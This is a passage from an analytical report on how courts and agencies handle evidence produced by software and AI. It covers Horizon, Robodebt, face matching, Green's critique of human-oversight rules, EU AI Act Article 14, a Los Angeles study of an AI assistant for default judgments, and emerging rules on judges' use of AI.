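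Supporters of reform expect the cost to fall with time. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from the professional body for legal executives, argues that courts would soon settle on what proof they need and lawyers would adjust. Arbuthnot told the Lords that a letter from the minister described France, Germany and India as stricter about computer evidence, and added that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This makes the worst predictions unlikely, but it doesn't show what the extra proof costs in those countries or how carefully their courts examine it.

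One way to limit the cost is the ministry's suggestion to change the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not for material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The idea is sensible, but the boundary is awkward. The ministry would also keep the current rule for breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result, and for reports of what police extracted from a phone, although the extraction software could miss a message.

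Chakrabarti's March amendment would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would spare the courts most of the routine work. Its weakness is that, like Robodebt, it would accept a computer's output when nobody challenged it. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, and so left the evidence unchallenged, because they thought they had no chance of proving that Horizon was wrong.

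The American committee's draft rule on deepfakes, a related problem, divides the burden of proof. A party who claims that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the recording is more likely than not to be genuine. This works fairly well for recordings, because people usually know whether they said the words attributed to them. It would have done little for the subpostmasters, who did not know which bug to allege.

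A duty to disclose comes closer to solving their problem. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties who use AI-generated evidence in civil cases must disclose the system, how it was trained and the prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). For software like Horizon, the equivalent would be a list of known bugs, recent changes and similar complaints from other users. A prosecutor could update and reuse the same list, so each case would need little extra work. Courts could then keep the presumption for most evidence and drop it when the list was missing or contained a relevant fault. Disclosure still depends on honesty, and the Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence. But it is easier to prove later that a prosecutor left something off a specific list than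 that they failed to volunteer it.

### What changes when the software learns

Robodebt did arithmetic, MiDAS followed rules and Horizon kept accounts, and none of the three learned from data. The lesson about silence still applies fully to systems that do, because a person who never opens the letter is in the same position whatever kind of software produced it. The lesson about who holds the evidence also applies, because a police force or its supplier can test a face-matching system far more easily than a defendant can.

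The rules on whether a computer was "working properly" carry over less well to AI. Horizon had bugs, and an engineer could in principle trace a false shortfall to one of them. A face-matching system can work exactly as its developers intended and still return the wrong person in a predictable share of searches. A prosecutor could then truthfully certify under section 69 that the system had no fault. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's consultation, argues that prosecutors should recognise the errors of probabilistic technology as important evidence for the defence. It also argues that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that the technology is reliable.

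Text written by a language model can also reach the court as somebody else's evidence. Calder and colleagues note that the output of police tools may itself become evidence. If a witness signs a statement drafted by ADA, the court will probably treat it as her evidence, and neither section 69 nor Rule 707 would clearly require anyone to prove that the software was reliable. The defence would have to find any error by questioning her.

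If a prosecutor had to prove that a face match was reliable, they would need results from tests that used images as poor as the one in the case and searched a gallery of similar size. Under the American committee's draft note, judges would also consider whether a system has been validated in similar circumstances. A certificate that the computer was working that day would not help, because a search that produces an innocent person's name usually runs without any fault.

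## What makes human oversight work

A tool can run without fault and still name an innocent person, so agencies usually promise that a human will check its outputs. *Human oversight* means having people who monitor a tool, check its outputs, and can reject them or stop its use. Lawmakers and courts often rely on the promise of oversight when they allow a tool. In Loomis, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS scores at sentencing partly because the judge still made the final decision.

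### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relying on human review usually runs as follows:

1. A person reviews each output before it takes effect.
2. That person can recognise errors.
3. They are free to override the tool, and willing to.
4. Their overrides improve outcomes.
5. The tool is therefore safe to use.

The premises all sound reasonable, but a reviewer corrects an error only if review, recognition and willingness come together in the same case. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Officials properly review 90% of them, recognise 60% of the errors they review, and override 80% of the errors they recognise. The share of errors they correct is

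$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 43\%$$

In an invented example, a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the officials who review its recommendations correct about 22 of them, leaving 28. They will also override some correct recommendations. If they override 3% of the 950 correct ones, they add about 29 errors, bringing the total to 57, more than the tool would have made alone. In this example, review helps only if officials wrongly override fewer than about 2.3% of the correct recommendations.

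In practice, human review falls short at each step. Sometimes nobody checks the AI's work, as when two US federal courts issued faulty AI-drafted orders without the usual review. More often, the check is too brief to find anything, as in the Los Angeles court described below.

Even a careful reviewer may not recognise an error. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites a study of London police who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. It also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, thinks the deeper problem is that an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which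 is harder than making a prediction themselves.

This explanation fits forecasts of human behaviour but fits other outputs less well. Checking whether a quotation appears in a file is much easier than finding the right quotation. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, could also check the output easily when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could open the family's records, also caught many wrong scores.

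Staff are formally free to override AI recommendations almost everywhere, though they may need a supervisor's approval or a written justification. Many overrides make decisions worse, as they did for about 90% of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

The conclusion would not follow even if every premise held. Some errors would remain, and a tool can do harm even when it makes no errors. Green gives the example of facial recognition, whose critics object to the surveillance itself and would object more if the technology worked perfectly.

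### Green's critique and the reply to it

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others require that staff keep their discretion, or that oversight be "meaningful", but none of the documents defines that word. Green concludes that the research supports none of these approaches, because people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them.

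He argues that the policies themselves also do harm by giving lawmakers and the public a false sense of security about tools that nobody should be using. If officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he says, they should improve it or stop using it. He finds a contradiction in Loomis. The court praised risk scores for improving sentencing but upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it, and a score that may never change a sentence cannot improve sentencing.

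The policies also shift blame. In Detroit, in the first known US case of a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". But he had put the system's error rate at 96%, and he and the companies had more say than any detective over whether Detroit used it.

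Green's evidence that blame shifts to front-line staff consists of examples like this one, so it does not establish how often this happens. Staff sometimes deserve the blame, as the detective in Kentucky would if Alain Vizcay Osorio's allegations are true. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is even harder to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected without such rules.

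The obvious reply to Green is that removing people would lose information and accountability. A hotline worker hears the caller's voice, and a benefits officer may learn that an applicant was in hospital. A person who signs a decision can also explain it, and can face an appeal or a disciplinary hearing if it was indefensible.

Green accepts much of this and rejects simply handing decisions to software. Before an agency used a tool, he would require it to publish a written justification, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and obtain approval after public review. The more a decision calls for individual discretion and the less trustworthy the tool, the smaller the role he would give the tool. For a decision that needs little discretion, he would rely mostly on a well-tested tool, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

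His demand for evidence answers the reply well, because although people have information that tools lack, only about a tenth of the bail judges used it well enough to beat the algorithm. His reliance on public approval is less convincing, because Robodebt had political approval too, though a published justification might have exposed the early doubts of government lawyers.

### What Article 14 requires

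Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

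These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so an agency could formally satisfy much of Article 14 and still have staff who approve everything. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard if the bias persists after training. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. Finding out whether people press the "reject" button at the right times requires a trial, since a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

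The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes identifying people by their faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may belong to the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and these areas include most of the uses in which a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

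How much a second reviewer helps depends on the evidence they examine. In the hypothetical search of 10 million photographs, a second officer comparing faces would raise the share of correct candidates only from 5.6% to 6.9%, while one officer with location records would raise it to 83%. The rule requires separate verification but does not require evidence other than the faces.

### Four minutes a case in Los Angeles

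The best evidence on human review of a language model's legal work comes from the default judgment study by Worledge and colleagues. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's staff are often the only check on a creditor's claim. Staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. For each request, the court's attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

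To find out how well this human review worked without AI, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy up old debts. Three law students independently assessed each case, and the majority view counted as the right answer. They found that:

- 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late;
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount;
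- 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

With 188 cases, the true share of cases with major defects could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong judgments a year in debt cases. In a sample of more than 90 requests, six had major defects. A human had the final say in all of these cases, but the court had not rejected any of the requests on the requirements they studied.

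The assistant first finds passages in the file that bear on a requirement and confirms that the wording appears there. It then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. The table shows how often they judged each requirement correctly, and how often the assistant would have been right on its own.

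| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

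On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.0%, and cut the time for each requirement by 25.9%. The share of wrong answers fell by nearly half, from about 12% to 6%.

It is less clear who would benefit. The study's figures imply that roughly nine tenths of the additional right answers came from no longer faulting sound claims, which helps creditors but offers little to a court that hardly ever rejects a claim. Defendants benefit when reviewers catch more bad claims. The students caught defects serious enough to prevent judgment in 8 of 11 reviews alone and 9 of 11 with the assistant. The improvement was much larger for inflated amounts, where they caught 11 of 18 alone and 17 of 18 with the assistant, although these numbers are also small.

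When the assistant's recommendation was wrong, students who saw it still usually answered correctly, but on several requirements they did so somewhat less often than unaided students did on the same items. Over-reliance therefore lost them a few right answers on most kinds of requirement, though correct advice gained them many more. The students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they were not just copying it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

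The study's conditions differed from the court's in ways that could change the results. The students had ten minutes a case and a checklist, so even without the assistant they rejected far more bad claims than the court does. With four minutes a case, the assistant might help more, because nobody could search the file by hand in that time. It might also lead to more over-reliance, because staff in a hurry could stop opening the links. Court staff know the work better than the students did, but they would use the assistant for months, long enough to become careless or to learn its weaknesses. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court. They also warn that a court may find it harder to change its current rules once they are built into software.

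### A register that relies on the caseworker

A Dutch city uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written law as a set of rules and does not learn from data. In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that Avola decides nothing automatically, because the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined this assurance with a method engineers use to prevent accidents.

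The method starts from a loss, here the denial of benefits to someone entitled to them. The analysts map who controls each part of the process and what information reaches them. They then work out which actions or omissions could lead to the loss. Eight people from the city, its ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part in the study.

In one scenario, Avola draws on out-of-date records and recommends a refusal. The caseworker thinks Avola simply applies the law, so they assume the recommendation is right and approve the refusal. The applicant complains, but the city gives the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the city won't discover that other applicants have the same problem, and the developer won't learn that something needs fixing.

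The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the city would have had trouble finding such evidence, because it did not track errors. In response to a question about error measurements in its own impact assessment, the city described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". The register's assurance could be true, and the caseworkers may be excellent at catching mistakes, but the city has no figures to show it.

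### What else an agency can do

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output can protect their judgment. Green considers this promising and cites laboratory studies in which it improved decisions. But a Los Angeles reviewer who had to search all 55 pages before seeing the assistant's output would lose most of the time it saves, so the measure suits short, serious decisions better than large volumes of paperwork. An agency could also require it in a random tenth of cases.

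Planting known errors directly measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. Experiments such as the one by Sekwenz and colleagues use this technique, but there is little evidence on how well it works as a routine safeguard in courts or agencies. It can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If staff catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 90 real ones, the tool probably made about 150 errors, of which staff missed about 60. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The catch rate is also too imprecise for judging individuals, since someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. Agencies should plant the errors in copies of closed cases, so that a missed error cannot harm anyone.

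Many agencies already require staff to record why they override a system's output. These records can help identify a fault when several people reject the output for the same reason, but having to write them can also discourage staff from rejecting it. One participant in the Avola study worried about this because caseworkers who depart from the recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the practices that still need evaluation. Asking staff for equally short reasons in a random sample of acceptances would reduce the pressure to agree.

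There is better evidence for audits by outsiders. The Los Angeles audit found defects that the court's own review had missed, and the Dutch inspectorate found errors in OxRec that had gone unnoticed for seven years. Audits can also take little labor. The students spent roughly 130 hours on the 188 cases, with three assessments per case and an average of 14 minutes per assessment. The sample should be random and include cases nobody disputed, because complaints come only from people who know something is wrong and are able to object.

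Validation on local data tests the tool before it affects anyone. Worledge and colleagues tested their assistant on 168 Los Angeles cases not used to build it, and assessed those cases afresh instead of treating the court's past decisions as the right answers. Under that standard, an assistant that approved every bad claim would have scored well for agreeing with the court. OxRec showed that testing the model once is not enough. An agency has to test the installed program and repeat the test after every update.

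All these measures can reveal a fault, but someone must then have the power to stop the tool. The Dutch probation service, for instance, kept using OxRec for more than half a year after hearing of its faults. No good studies compare agencies that give this power to different people. A manager whose budget depends on the tool has a reason to hesitate before stopping it, so it seems sensible to set a limit in advance, such as a maximum error rate in the monthly audit, and to let someone outside the department enforce it. The agency also needs a way of working without the tool, so that it can pause the tool without first making new arrangements.

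### Rules for judges who use AI

Courts have begun to write rules for their own use of AI, and most of these rules rely on the judge as the safeguard. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, says that AI will support judges' decisions but not replace them. According to Legal Cheek, judges must review, verify and approve every output they use, and remain fully accountable. The statement also makes one steering group responsible for overseeing all AI tools for judges, from development to everyday use, and for hearing concerns about them. This arrangement is closer to what Green has in mind, because it makes an institution answerable for the choice of tool.

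US federal courts have interim guidance on AI from July 2025. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) says it advises judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, and to verify all AI-generated content independently. It asks judges to consider disclosing AI use but does not require it. A task force has since made 30 recommendations and may issue more guidance within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as a Texas judge told Law360 for *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

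State rules vary more. New York's interim policy of October 2025 covers judges and other staff, limits them to approved generative AI products and requires training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). But the National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state system specifically requiring AI training for judges. A model policy that California's courts presented in April 2025 applied to judges only outside their adjudicative role, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), and individual courts could ban generative AI.

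The rules also differ on legal research. Pennsylvania's interim policy allows AI for preliminary research if a human reviews the results, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can Judges Use AI?* The English guidance warns against using AI for legal research or analysis but accepts it for summarising long texts, according to *AI and the Judiciary* by the law firm Wiggin. Treating summaries as the safer use is questionable, since omissions from a summary are harder to find than invented citations.

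A few judges disclose more about their use of AI than the rules require. In August 2026, Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, published a statement of how she uses it, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She uses AI to research the law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in rulings, but not to establish facts or decide how the law applies to them. Lawyers who know this can look for the mistakes AI might make in those tasks. However, a general statement may not show whether AI contributed to a particular ruling.

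An instruction to verify everything probably prevents some invented citations, but none of these policies appears to specify how much time a judge should have for checking or how a court would find out whether the checks work.

### Matching the measures to the tool

The right oversight measures depend on how the tool is used and who can catch its errors. If an output takes effect by default, someone has to check it before it does. If people tend to follow the tool, they need to form their own view or consult other evidence before accepting its output. Some errors can't be seen in a single case, so finding them requires tests and audits of many cases. If the affected person is most likely to spot a mistake, they need to see the output and the underlying record in time to object.

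The table applies this reasoning to four tools. Nobody has tested these combinations, so the last two rows are judgments based on the cases and studies above.

| | Pretrial risk score | Face match | Draft witness statement | Automatic debt notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Advice to a judge, with no effect if ignored | A lead that can quickly become an arrest | Stays in the file unless someone changes it | Takes effect unless the recipient objects |
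| Reliance | Often modest, but stronger for official recommendations | Can be heavy when police have no other suspect | Probably heavy, but hardly measured | Total, since no official decides |
| Visibility | Poor: nobody sees what a detained person would have done | Good if someone checks an alibi, but often only after the arrest | Good for additions, poor for omissions | Poor: silence looks like agreement |
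| Contestability | The defendant can correct the data but cannot disprove the prediction | Poor unless police disclose the search | The witness can correct it before signing; the defence needs the recording | Poor for people who have moved, are ill or lack records |
| Measures to put first | Local validation, repeated after updates; studies of how judges use the score | Evidence that does not depend on appearance; disclosure in the warrant application; a log of every search and its result | Noting the key facts before reading the draft; keeping the draft and recording; random outside audits | An official's check of the records before any debt stands; audits of undisputed debts; power to suspend the whole scheme |
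| Measure likely to disappoint | Asking the judge to spot individual wrong scores | A second person comparing the same two photographs | The officer's signature | A right of appeal by itself |
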